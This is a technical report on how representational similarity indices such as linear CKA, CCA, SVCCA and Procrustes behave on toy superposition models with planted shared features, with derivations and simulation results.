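# Representational similarity indices tested on toy superposition models with planted shared features

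## Similarity indices, superposition and planted features

A similarity index takes the activations of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (a match). An activation is the output of a single neuron for a single input, so a layer of 500 neurons turns each image or sentence into a list of 500 numbers. Because the neurons of two networks have no common labels and the two layers may differ in width, the indices compare patterns across many inputs instead of comparing the lists entry by entry. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted such an index to study whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, which layers correspond across architectures, and how much the training data matter.

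Readers tend to treat a similarity index's score as a measure of how much two networks have in common. One way to define this is to count the features they share, where a feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents. Suppose each network stores ten features and they share six. An index might return 0.6, 0.3 or 0.9 for this pair. Does the score rise if they share a seventh feature? Does it stay the same if one network has to fit its ten features into four neurons?

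Researchers can't answer these questions with an ordinary trained network because they don't have the lists. In a toy model, they write the lists before computing the score.

### Features, directions and superposition

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that a human can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the third and admit that it is slightly circular. Synthetic data avoid this problem but are less realistic. The experimenter generates a vector z of n numbers for each input and defines each entry as a feature, so the number of these planted features is known.

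A network with m neurons then maps the feature values linearly to activations, y = Az, where the encoder matrix A has m rows and n columns. Column i of A is the direction that the network gives to feature i, and the feature's value scales that column. The network is in superposition when m is smaller than n. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference. The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix G = AᵀA are the inner products between different features' directions, which measure this overlap, and the diagonal entries are the directions' squared lengths.

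Superposition is easy to confuse with the milder case in which neurons respond to mixtures of features but the features don't interfere. For example, if a network has one neuron for each feature and its whole activation space is rotated, every neuron then responds to a mixture of features, but the feature directions remain at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a decoder of some stated kind must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

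Most of this work builds on a toy model from Elhage and colleagues, a small autoencoder trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. They draw each feature value in the input vector z independently. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses z to y = Az and then approximates z as ReLU(Aᵀy + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature's error by an importance that the experimenter chooses.

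A simple example has two features and one neuron, with A = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions along a line. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then y = 0.8, the raw reconstruction is (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU turns it into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel, y is zero, and the network loses both. When each feature is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on about one in ten thousand, and the network gains far more from storing the second feature than it loses on those inputs.

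Without the ReLU, the network never represents more than m features. Its loss has one term that rewards representing a feature and another that penalises overlap between feature directions, and the network minimises the loss by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss on inputs where only one feature is active, and a negative offset can cancel small positive overlaps. Elhage and colleagues show the transition to superposition with five features and two neurons. On dense data, the network stores the two most important features at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

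A trained network may not store every feature planted in the data. Column i of A has length near 1 if the network represents feature i and near 0 if it dropped the feature, so the sum of the squared entries of A is roughly the number of stored features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) divides that sum by the number of neurons to get features per neuron, and shows that the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix grow as compression increases. An experimenter can also set A directly instead of training a network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) draw the entries of A at random and set whole columns to zero for the features that a given network should lack.

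It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to generalise but are much less sure about the geometry, including the pentagons. This uncertainty matters less for testing an index, because if an index miscounts features that are independent, linear and fully known, there is no obvious reason to trust it when they are none of these. Success in the toy setting would be weaker evidence about how the index performs on real networks than failure would be.

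### Why compressed features are not lost

A network with fewer neurons than features can preserve all the information about those features if few are active at once, so a low similarity score between two such networks is not necessarily fair. In general, information is lost, because with m equations and n > m unknowns, infinitely many feature vectors z produce the same activations y. But if at most k of the n features are active on any input, nearly all of those candidates are ruled out, and under suitable conditions only the true one remains. This is the central result of compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

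The conditions require the matrix A to approximately preserve distances between k-sparse vectors, so that two different sets of active features never produce nearly the same activations. Matrices with random Gaussian entries do this with high probability once m is of the order of k ln(n/k). Liu and colleagues measure width in units of k ln(n/k) and warn that the true threshold may differ from it by a constant factor. For n = 1,000 features, the formula gives about 39 neurons when 8 features are active at a time and about 176 when 64 are active.

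With a fixed number of features active, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 features with 8 active adds only five or six neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that this doesn't apply to their own model, where each feature has a fixed probability of being active. Doubling the number of features there also doubles the number active at once, so the required width grows in proportion to the number of features, and fitting more features into the same width requires greater sparsity.

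Recovery also depends on the decoder. The guarantees assume one that solves an optimisation problem for each input, which is more powerful than the toy autoencoder's single layer. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width linear in k up to a logarithmic factor. Linear decoders also do worse in the two-feature, one-neuron case. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of their variance, while no linear decoder explains more than half.

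Two networks of a few dozen neurons can therefore each hold the same thousand features in recoverable form, even when their activations look quite different. In that case, they share a thousand features. Below the threshold, the number of shared features is less clear. If one network can separate two features and the other cannot, Liu and colleagues count that as a real difference. This seems correct, because a feature that no decoder can recover is not stored in any useful sense.

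### The indices

All the indices compare the activations of two networks on the same d inputs. The activations of the first network form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and those of the second form Y. Each column is centered by subtracting its mean. The networks may have different widths, m₁ and m₂. Below, ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of M (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and N(M) is its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). P and Q are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of X and Y. They preserve the space that each network's activations span but discard all information about scale within it.

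| Index | Formula | Changes to the activations that leave the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation; uniform rescaling |
| CCA, mean correlation | N(PᵀQ) / min(m₁, m₂) | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | As CCA, on the retained directions only | Rotation; uniform rescaling; other invertible maps only if the retained subspace stays the same |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ | Uniform rescaling |
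| Procrustes similarity | N(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) | Rotation; uniform rescaling |
| Regression R², X from Y | ‖QᵀX‖² / ‖X‖² | Any invertible linear map of Y; rotation or uniform rescaling of X |

**Linear CKA**, centered kernel alignment with a linear kernel, compares the networks through pairs of inputs. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product between the first network's responses to every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, so it is high when inputs that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other. The equivalent formula in the table sums the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA as a sum of squared overlaps between the two networks' principal components, each weighted by the variance of both components, so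 directions with little variance contribute little.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of the first network's neurons and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across inputs, with correlation ρ₁. It then finds the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats until there are as many pairs as the narrower network has dimensions. The usual summary is the mean of the ρᵢ, though some authors average the squares. Low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones.

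Researchers disagree about whether a similarity index should be invariant to every invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues argued for this invariance in 2017 on the grounds that the next layer of a network can undo such a map by adjusting its weights, so the map doesn't change what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training does depend on scale, and that in practice scale is consistent across networks and useful. They also prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an index with this invariance gives every full-rank representation the same score, so the index is informative only when there are more inputs than neurons.

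Raghu and colleagues proposed **SVCCA**, which keeps enough of the top singular directions of each network's activations to explain a fixed share of the variance (they recommend 99%), then runs CCA on those directions. This guards against noise in directions with almost no variance, but it makes the score depend on the cutoff.

**Projection-weighted CCA** (Morcos et al., 2018) is a weighted mean of all the canonical correlations. The weight αᵢ of the i-th correlation is the sum of the absolute inner products between the i-th canonical variable and each neuron of the first network, so correlations that account for more of that network's activity get more weight. Because the weights come from only one network, swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating the first network's neurons can also change it, because the weights use absolute values. Using squared inner products instead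 of absolute ones, and ρᵢ² instead of ρᵢ, gives the regression R² in the last row of the table.

**Procrustes** analysis rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the squared error after the best rotation, ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N(XᵀY), where N is the sum of the singular values. X and Y are first scaled to norm 1, so the distance lies between 0 and 2, and Procrustes similarity is 1 minus half that distance. If the networks differ in width, the narrower one's activations are padded with columns of zeros. Procrustes is closely related to CKA, which also uses the singular values of XᵀY but sums their squares, so a weakly shared direction contributes relatively more to Procrustes similarity than to CKA.

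Some experiments use other scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, tabulates the similarity between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two tables' entries above the diagonal. Linear-regression R² is the share of one network's variance that a linear fit from the other explains, and it can differ greatly depending on which network is used to predict the other. Soft matching pairs neurons with similar responses and, if the networks differ in width, lets a neuron split its weight among several partners. It extends the one-to-one matching that Li and colleagues tried in 2015. Rotating a network's activations changes the soft-matching score but not CKA or Procrustes.

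In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) interpret this variety by matching each index to an observer who may use only certain maps, such as rotations or any linear map, to predict one representation from the other. Two networks may look different to an observer limited to rotations but identical to one allowed a wider set of maps, so choosing an index means deciding in advance which differences to ignore.

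CKA's reputation rests largely on a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random weights and, for each layer of one copy, found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. The differences were smaller for the encoders of Transformer language models, where every index did reasonably well and CCA sometimes beat linear CKA. The test checks whether an index ranks the corresponding layer first, which it can do even if its score has no fixed relation to the number of features the layers share.

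### Feature overlap, and a case where the indices get it right

Checking a score against the feature lists requires a number for the lists too. If the networks store l₁ and l₂ features and have s of them in common, Liu and colleagues define the feature overlap as

u = s / √(l₁l₂).

It is 0 for disjoint lists and 1 for identical ones. When both lists have length l, it is the shared fraction s/l.

Three of the indices return exactly u in a case that can be worked by hand. Each network has one neuron per feature, all features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and there are enough inputs for chance correlations to vanish. The networks are the pair from the beginning, with ten features each and six in common, so the data contain fourteen planted features and u = 0.6.

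The columns of X are now the first network's features themselves. XᵀX is a ten-by-ten matrix with d on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and so is YᵀY. XᵀY has the entry d in six places, one for each shared feature, and zeros everywhere else. Then:

- **Linear CKA.** ‖XᵀY‖² is 6d², and ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are each √10·d. The score is 6d²/10d² = 0.6.
- **Procrustes similarity.** The six nonzero singular values of XᵀY add up to 6d, and ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ are each √(10d). The score is 6d/10d = 0.6.
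- **Mean canonical correlation.** Each shared feature gives a correlation of 1, and the four dimensions left over in each network give correlations of 0. The mean is 0.6.

Replacing ten with l and six with s gives s/l each time. SVCCA gives the same score here, because dropping any one of ten equal directions would lose 10% of the variance, and a 99% cutoff allows a loss of only 1%. Regression R² is also 0.6, in both directions. Projection-weighted CCA gives 0.6 if the canonical variables coincide with the individual features, but the tied correlations allow other choices of canonical variables, which change the weights. Rotating either network's neurons changes none of the three scores worked out above, although every neuron may then respond to a mixture of features.

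CCA matches the overlap u only when the two feature lists are the same length. Suppose one network stores five features and a second stores twenty, including those five. The overlap u is 5/√100 = 0.5, and CKA and Procrustes similarity both return 0.5. Mean canonical correlation returns 1, because it divides by the width of the narrower network and every feature in that network has a perfect match in the other. Regression gives 1 when it predicts the small network from the large one and 0.25 in the other direction. All of these scores are correct, and a score of 1 here means that one list contains the other. The overlap u can't distinguish this case from two lists of ten with five features in common, where it is also 0.5.

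Scores differ from u only if one of this baseline case's conditions is relaxed. Having fewer neurons than features lowers the scores even when the lists are identical, and when features have unequal variance or are correlated, a few dominant directions can determine the result.

### What tracking shared features demands

To track shared features, an index must give a score that rises whenever u rises, and equal scores must mean equal overlap, even when the networks being compared differ in width. The score does not have to equal u.

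An index can meet the first requirement at every fixed width and still fail the second. For example, an index could return u, the fraction of features a pair shares, for networks with one neuron per feature, and u/2 for networks with half as many neurons. It would rank every pair correctly within either group, but a wide pair sharing 60% of its features would score 0.6, while a narrow pair with identical features would score 0.5. This is a rank inversion, because the pair that shares less gets the higher score.

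The researchers who proposed these indices did not claim to meet either demand. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should focus on. Ding and colleagues judge indices by whether they respond to changes in what a network can do, which is a different but reasonable standard. Liu and colleagues, whose results are the strongest evidence against the feature-counting interpretation, say that the linear indices are not flawed, but that they compare activations, which can give a different result from comparing features.

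Still, people often compare networks of different widths and draw conclusions about content. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks have higher CKA with one another, approaching 1 as width grows, and concluded that wider networks learn more similar representations. Wider networks may well share more features, or they may share the same features that narrow networks share and pack them less tightly, as Liu and colleagues suggest. We could not distinguish these explanations with an index that failed the second demand.

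## Theory: two networks that store the same features

Two networks with identical feature lists have an overlap u of 1, so a similarity score below 1 must have another cause. Liu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, linear CKA and RSA scores depend only on how the two networks arrange their feature directions.

### From activations to Gram matrices

Let Z be the table of planted feature values, with one row per input and one column per feature, and let A and B be the encoder matrices of the two networks. Their activations are X = ZAᵀ and Y = ZBᵀ. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and that the number of inputs d is large. Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which simplifies in four steps.

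1. Because the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, ZᵀZ is approximately d times the identity matrix.
2. XᵀY equals AZᵀZBᵀ, which is therefore approximately d·ABᵀ.
3. The squared norm of ABᵀ is the trace of ABᵀBAᵀ. Moving the last factor to the front leaves the trace unchanged and gives tr(AᵀA·BᵀB), or tr(G_A G_B), where G_A and G_B are the two Gram matrices.
4. The same steps turn ‖XᵀX‖ into d‖G_A‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ into d‖G_B‖, and the factors of d cancel.

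The result is

CKA → tr(G_A G_B) / (‖G_A‖ ‖G_B‖).

The numerator is the sum of the entrywise products of the two Gram matrices, so this expression is their cosine similarity, and the feature values no longer appear in it.

RSA has the same limit. For inputs i and j, the first network's similarity table contains the inner product zᵢᵀG_A zⱼ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the feature values on those inputs. Across pairs of different inputs, these entries average zero, and their covariance with the second network's entries is tr(G_A G_B). Dividing by the two standard deviations, ‖G_A‖ and ‖G_B‖, gives the same cosine.

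The score is 1 only if the two Gram matrices are proportional, which means that one encoder is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Any difference in the angles between features or in their relative lengths lowers the score below 1, even when both networks store every feature.

### Independent random encoders

To see how far the score can fall, suppose the entries of both encoders are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix then has mean m and variance 2m, and each off-diagonal entry has mean zero and variance m.

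The off-diagonal entries of the two networks are unrelated, so their products average out and only the diagonal contributes to the numerator, which has expected value nm². The expected squared norm of one Gram matrix is nm² + 2nm from the diagonal plus n(n − 1)m from everything else, or nm(m + n + 1) in total. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1).

Strictly, this is a ratio of averages, not an average ratio, but the difference is negligible for matrices of this size.

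With n = 1,000 features, two networks of m = 100 neurons score about 0.09, and two networks of m = 500 neurons score about 0.33. At m = 100, a typical off-diagonal entry is a tenth of a diagonal one, so its square is a hundredth of the diagonal entry's square. But each feature has 999 off-diagonal entries, and their squares add up to about ten times the square of its diagonal entry.

At m = n there is no compression, but the CKA score is still only 0.50. A square random encoder is invertible, so a linear map can recover every feature exactly, but its feature directions have uneven lengths and angles that the other network doesn't share. Unrelated geometry therefore lowers CKA even without superposition. For CKA to reach 0.9, each network would need about nine neurons per feature.

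If the networks differ in width, each contributes its own factor, √(m/(m + n + 1)). Comparing a 100-neuron network with the uncompressed features gives about 0.30, and replacing those features with a second 100-neuron network multiplies this by about 0.30 again.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory by simulation with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs. They drew feature values uniformly between 0 and 1, kept the k largest on each input and set the rest to zero, for k = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They varied the width from 0.2 to 5 times k ln(n/k) and averaged over 200 pairs of random encoders at each width. CKA, RSA and regression R² all fell as compression increased, as predicted. The simulated features don't have mean zero, but CKA's centering removes the mean.

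At a given width, the predicted score doesn't depend on k, but the width needed for recovery does. One unit of width is about 12 neurons when 2 features are active at a time, 39 when 8 are active, and 176 when 64 are active. The formula gives scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.15 at these widths. Sparser features therefore make the problem worse, because a network can store them recoverably in fewer neurons, where the score is lower. Even the widest networks in the simulation, with about 880 neurons, have a predicted score of only 0.47.

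### Opposite pairs and pentagons

Feature directions in trained networks are not random. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, they form opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, which raises the question of whether regular arrangements avoid the problem.

A network can store 64 features as opposite pairs in 32 neurons. Each row of its Gram matrix has a 1 on the diagonal, a −1 in the column of the feature's partner, and zeros elsewhere, so the matrix has a squared norm of 128. If a second network also uses opposite pairs but gives every feature a different partner than the first network does, the −1 entries never coincide. Only the diagonal then contributes to the numerator, which is 64, so CKA is 64/128 = 0.5. If the second network's pairs are random, a few may match by chance, but the expected CKA is about 0.51.

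There is little reason to expect two such networks to pair the same features. If the features are independent, equally common and equally important, every pairing gives the same loss, and the random starting weights determine which one each network learns.

The value of 0.5 is also m/n. Independent encoders that spread their directions evenly, so that every direction in activation space has the same variance, have an expected CKA of m/n, compared with m/(m + n + 1) for Gaussian encoders. Even spreading removes the reduction in CKA caused by uneven geometry, but compression still lowers it. The two expected values are nearly equal under heavy compression (0.10 and 0.09 at m = 100) and differ most at m = n, where even spreading gives 1.

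The indices can do worse when the networks store five features in two neurons as a regular pentagon. Suppose one network places features 1 to 5 in order around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and another places them in steps of 144 degrees. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every entry of ABᵀ is zero, so CKA, CCA, Procrustes similarity and regression R² are all 0. Two networks with no features in common would get the same score. There are twelve ways to arrange five features around a pentagon, counting rotations and mirror images of an arrangement as the same. One of the twelve has a CKA of 1 with a given arrangement, five have 0.6, five have 0.4 and one has 0.

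### Regression, CCA and Procrustes

Liu and colleagues also derive the regression score, in an appendix. The best linear prediction of the second network from the first uses the weights BAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The unexplained part is B(I − P_A)z, where P_A is the projection of feature space onto the m dimensions that the first encoder preserves. R² is therefore

1 − ‖B(I − P_A)‖² / ‖B‖².

For independent Gaussian encoders with m no larger than n, the expected regression score is m/n, because the m preserved dimensions contain on average a fraction m/n of the squared length of each row of B. The score is thus 0.1 at m = 100 but reaches 1 at m = n, because a fitted linear map can undo uneven geometry but can't restore dimensions that the first encoder discarded.

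Their derivations don't cover CCA, SVCCA or Procrustes. The scores below for these three indices are this report's own calculation from standard random-matrix results, under the same assumptions, and they have not been tested in any published simulation.

The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two m-dimensional subspaces of feature space that the encoders preserve. For two random subspaces, the mean squared cosine is m/n, the same as regression R². When m is much smaller than n, the correlations are approximately the singular values of an m-by-m matrix of independent entries with variance 1/n. These singular values average (8/(3π))√(m/n), or about 0.85√(m/n). The same approximation holds for Procrustes similarity, which is the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ divided by ‖A‖ ‖B‖. At m/n = 0.1, the mean canonical correlation and Procrustes similarity are both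 about 0.27.

The 0.85 rule becomes inaccurate as m approaches n, so the two wider columns use the large-matrix limits for the given ratio. All values are for two networks that store the same 1,000 features through independent Gaussian encoders.

| Index | m = 100 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, RSA | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Regression R², mean squared canonical correlation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
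| Mean canonical correlation | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Procrustes similarity and the mean canonical correlation give higher scores than CKA because they sum singular values without squaring them. The higher scores don't make them better at detecting the shared features, and a score of 0.27 for identical feature lists is still badly misleading if someone reads it as the overlap between the lists.

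SVCCA scores are close to CCA scores under heavy compression, where every direction in activation space has non-negligible variance. At m = 100, SVCCA's 99% cutoff removes only about two directions. At m = n, many directions are weak, and the cutoff removes almost a quarter of them, which lowers the mean correlation from 1 to about 0.83.

CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps therefore helps only when the networks preserve the same subspace. *SVCCA* (2017) introduces its index with a toy regression task in which two networks look very different neuron by neuron but nearly identical along their top SVCCA directions. Both networks contain the same information in a form that a linear map can match, but two compressed networks can contain the same sparse features without any such match.

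As of October 2026, no published work appears to test SVCCA or Procrustes on networks in superposition. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses toy models in superposition but scores them by matching neurons.

The nearest result for SVCCA comes from neuroscience. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) study how recording only a few of a brain region's neurons affects measured similarity. They model this by multiplying the full population's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is mathematically the same operation as a random encoder. In one test, they compare two identical populations after projecting only one of them. The true similarity is 1, but with about 20 projected neurons, both CKA and an SVCCA limited to the top ten components fall well below it. This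 happens because the principal components of the projected activations become mixtures of the original ones, with weaker components mixing first.

Liu and colleagues give every feature the same variance, whereas the populations that Kang and colleagues study have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Strong directions survive compression better, so the scores in the table don't carry over to those populations. This dependence on strength can also reverse the ranking of two models. In one of Kang and colleagues' synthetic examples, a model that matches the brain on its weaker components has the higher true SVCCA, but it scores below a model that matches on the strongest three when only 30 neurons are available.

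The closest test of Procrustes involves no compression. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares pairs of synthetic 64-dimensional representations with a preset correlation between 0.1 and 0.9. Each representation is whitened, so its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The test fits a rotation on 50,000 points and scores how well it aligns the differences between held-out points. The rotation recovers the preset correlation with an average error of −0.004. An unrestricted linear map overshoots by 0.063 on average, returning 0.151 when the true value is 0.1. A rotation therefore measures shared signal well when nothing is compressed, and the low Procrustes scores in the table come from the encoders, not from a general weakness of the method.

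### Would two trained networks have unrelated encoders?

Independent encoders are close to the worst case, with only special arrangements such as the two pentagons scoring lower. A simple calculation shows how quickly the score recovers if the encoders are related. Suppose each entry of B has correlation c with the corresponding entry of A, after whatever rotation lines them up best. CKA is then approximately

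c² + (1 − c²) · m/(m + n + 1).

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, a correlation of 0.5 raises the score from 0.09 to 0.32, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 0.83. So the size of the effect in practice depends heavily on the correlation c, which the theory does not predict.

Liu and colleagues state the assumption and mention some evidence against it from neuroscience. Some kinds of neuron, such as complex cells in the primary visual cortex and cells that respond to faces, have similar tuning across individuals and even species.

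Liu and colleagues' other main assumption, that features are uncorrelated, is connected to this one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies autoencoders trained on correlated features. If the autoencoder is linear, the optimal Gram matrix is the projection onto the top m principal components of the features. When those components are well separated in variance, the data determine them, so two networks trained on the same data have the same Gram matrix and a CKA of 1, however strong the compression. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every set of m dimensions is equally good, so the data don't determine which one a network learns. Liu and colleagues therefore assume the case in which the data do the least to make two networks' Gram matrices match.

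With a ReLU, the arrangement of features depends on the number of neurons. Prieto and colleagues train small autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six neurons, the ReLU network learns the same circular arrangement as the linear one. With six to ten neurons, it arranges the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it places each feature at right angles to the others. The correlations therefore affect the arrangement most when compression is heaviest, which is also where independent encoders would give the lowest scores.

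They find something similar in a larger model that compresses the presence or absence of 10,000 words in passages of Wikipedia text. With 200 neurons, related words form distinct clusters. The clusters weaken at 800 neurons but return if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors the projection onto principal components because its squared weights add up to only m, while storing each feature at full length and filtering out the interference requires a total of roughly the number of features. Most large networks are trained with some weight decay and on correlated data, which is a serious reason to expect their encoders to be related.

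Some direct evidence comes from language models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs features whose activations correlate across models, then applies SVCCA to the weights that define those features. It reports similar feature spaces across models, which would be surprising if their encoders were independent.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue more generally in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks leave networks little freedom. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map (plus a constant) in two adjacent layers, the individual neurons that the task forces the earlier layer to use also match, apart from scale. They also prove that a linear match at the last layer extends back through the earlier ones. Both theorems require networks with little spare capacity and a task that is sufficiently hard in a defined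 sense.

Opposite pairs show why those conditions matter. Two networks that pair the features differently both perfectly reproduce every input with one active feature, and both use every neuron. But no linear map turns one network's activations into the other's, because features that are exact opposites in the first network lie on different neurons in the second. An autoencoding task with very sparse features evidently doesn't constrain the middle layer enough to make the networks match. It is unclear whether the layers of a large network are constrained enough.

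The values in the table are probably too low for networks trained on the same data. They show that identical features don't guarantee a high score, but not that real networks with identical features would score 0.09.

### Is the low score a mistake?

One could argue that the low scores are correct, because networks with different geometry do differ for any linear readout.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this reply precise. They choose a target, one number for each input, and fit the best linear readout of it from each network. They measure how well the two readouts agree and average over random targets. If the fit penalises large weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. If it penalises the variance of the readout instead, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. For Procrustes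 distance, they prove only bounds. A small distance guarantees that the readouts are similar on average, but a large one doesn't guarantee that they differ, especially when the difference between the networks is spread over many dimensions.

For uncorrelated features with equal variance, the score is the same whether the targets are random or the planted features themselves. When the target is planted feature i, the readout is that feature's value times its squared length, plus every other feature's value weighted by its entry in row i of the Gram matrix. The two networks' readouts contain the same signal but different interference. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, signal makes up only about 9% of each readout's variance. The agreement between the two readouts is also 9%, which the CKA score accurately reflects.

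The argument is weak because its readouts have no threshold. Suppose two features out of 1,000 are active at a time, each with value 1, in a network of 500 neurons. When a feature is present, its readout, scaled by the squared length of its direction, is about 1. When it is absent, the interference is typically about 0.06. Neurons in the next layer with a threshold of 0.5 would identify practically every feature correctly in both networks. Yet CKA is 0.33, because each feature is absent on 99.8% of inputs, and the small errors on those inputs add up to twice the variance of the signal. The low score is therefore a poor guide here even to what the next layer can use.

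With 64 features active in 176 neurons, the typical interference is about 0.6, and no threshold would work reliably. Sparse optimisation might still recover the features, but the next layer of an ordinary network doesn't perform it, so the defender's argument is much better here.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes features that a network represents linearly, as a weighted sum of directions, from features that a linear readout can access to within a fixed error. For n features with at most k active, linear access requires a width of at least order (k²/ln k)·ln(n/k), and order k² ln n is enough. Sparse recovery requires only order k ln(n/k). Adding a threshold to the readout doesn't change the requirement for access much. At widths between those required for sparse recovery and for linear access, networks can store features that their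 next layer can't read directly.

A linear readout can work even when the feature directions aren't close to right angles to each other. It is enough for the readout weights for each feature to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features. With uncompressed random encoders, for example, the right weights recover every feature exactly from both networks, but CKA is only 0.50 because its readout penalizes large weights and so can't use the ones it needs. Without that penalty, a linear readout would treat the networks as equivalent, as CCA does.

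Some of the disagreement arises because people want to know different things. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) distinguishes how well two sets of embeddings agree as they are from how well they agree after fitting a linear map between them, and treats a shared geometry as a stronger claim than a good fit. Networks in superposition can fail both tests while storing the same features. Almudévar and Ortega propose a definition that ignores geometry. Under it, two representations are similar if, once you know either one, the other tells you nothing more about the input. Two compressed networks that both allow exact recovery of the same features, and store nothing else, fully meet this definition, so an index consistent with it should give them a score of 1.

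That definition seems too broad for many purposes. It also makes a representation equivalent to any scrambled version of itself that is reversible in principle, but a network can't use information it has no practical way to extract. Counting features is stricter because it requires particular variables and a decoder that can realistically recover them.

Kang and colleagues treat the drop as an error to be corrected because they have a well-defined target, the score for the complete population of neurons. Someone counting shared features also has a target, u, and for them a score of 0.09 is wrong when two networks store the same recoverable features. The same score is right for someone asking whether a linear readout with small weights and no threshold would behave similarly on both networks.

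## Theory and simulation: networks that share only some features

Two networks with identical features and independent random encoders can score as low as 0.09 on linear CKA. A pair with fewer features in common could get the same score if it were less compressed, so whether linear CKA still tracks feature overlap depends on how overlap and compression combine when both vary.

### Overlap and compression multiply

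Liu and colleagues extend their Gaussian simulation to networks that share only some features. Each network stores l features, and the two networks share s of them, so the data contain 2l − s planted features and the overlap u is s/l. As before, they set an encoder's column to zero for each feature its network should lack.

They again write CKA for these networks as the cosine between the two Gram matrices, but they find the effects of overlap and compression hard to separate analytically, so they use simulation. The two effects can be separated analytically for independent Gaussian encoders. The derivation below is original to this report.

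1. A network's Gram matrix is zero outside the rows and columns of its own features, so only features that both networks store contribute to the numerator, tr(G_A G_B).
2. The off-diagonal entries of the two matrices are unrelated and average out. Each shared feature contributes m₁m₂ through the diagonal, where m₁ and m₂ are the two widths. The expected numerator is s·m₁m₂.
3. The expected squared norm of the first Gram matrix is l·m₁(m₁ + l + 1), as in the case of identical lists but with l in place of n. The second has the same form.
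4. Dividing the numerator by the two norms leaves s/l, which is u, and one factor for each network.

The result is

CKA ≈ u · √(m₁/(m₁ + l + 1)) · √(m₂/(m₂ + l + 1)).

Halving the overlap halves the score at any width. If the networks store different numbers of features, l₁ and l₂, each factor uses its own network's count, and the first term becomes s/√(l₁l₂), which still equals u.

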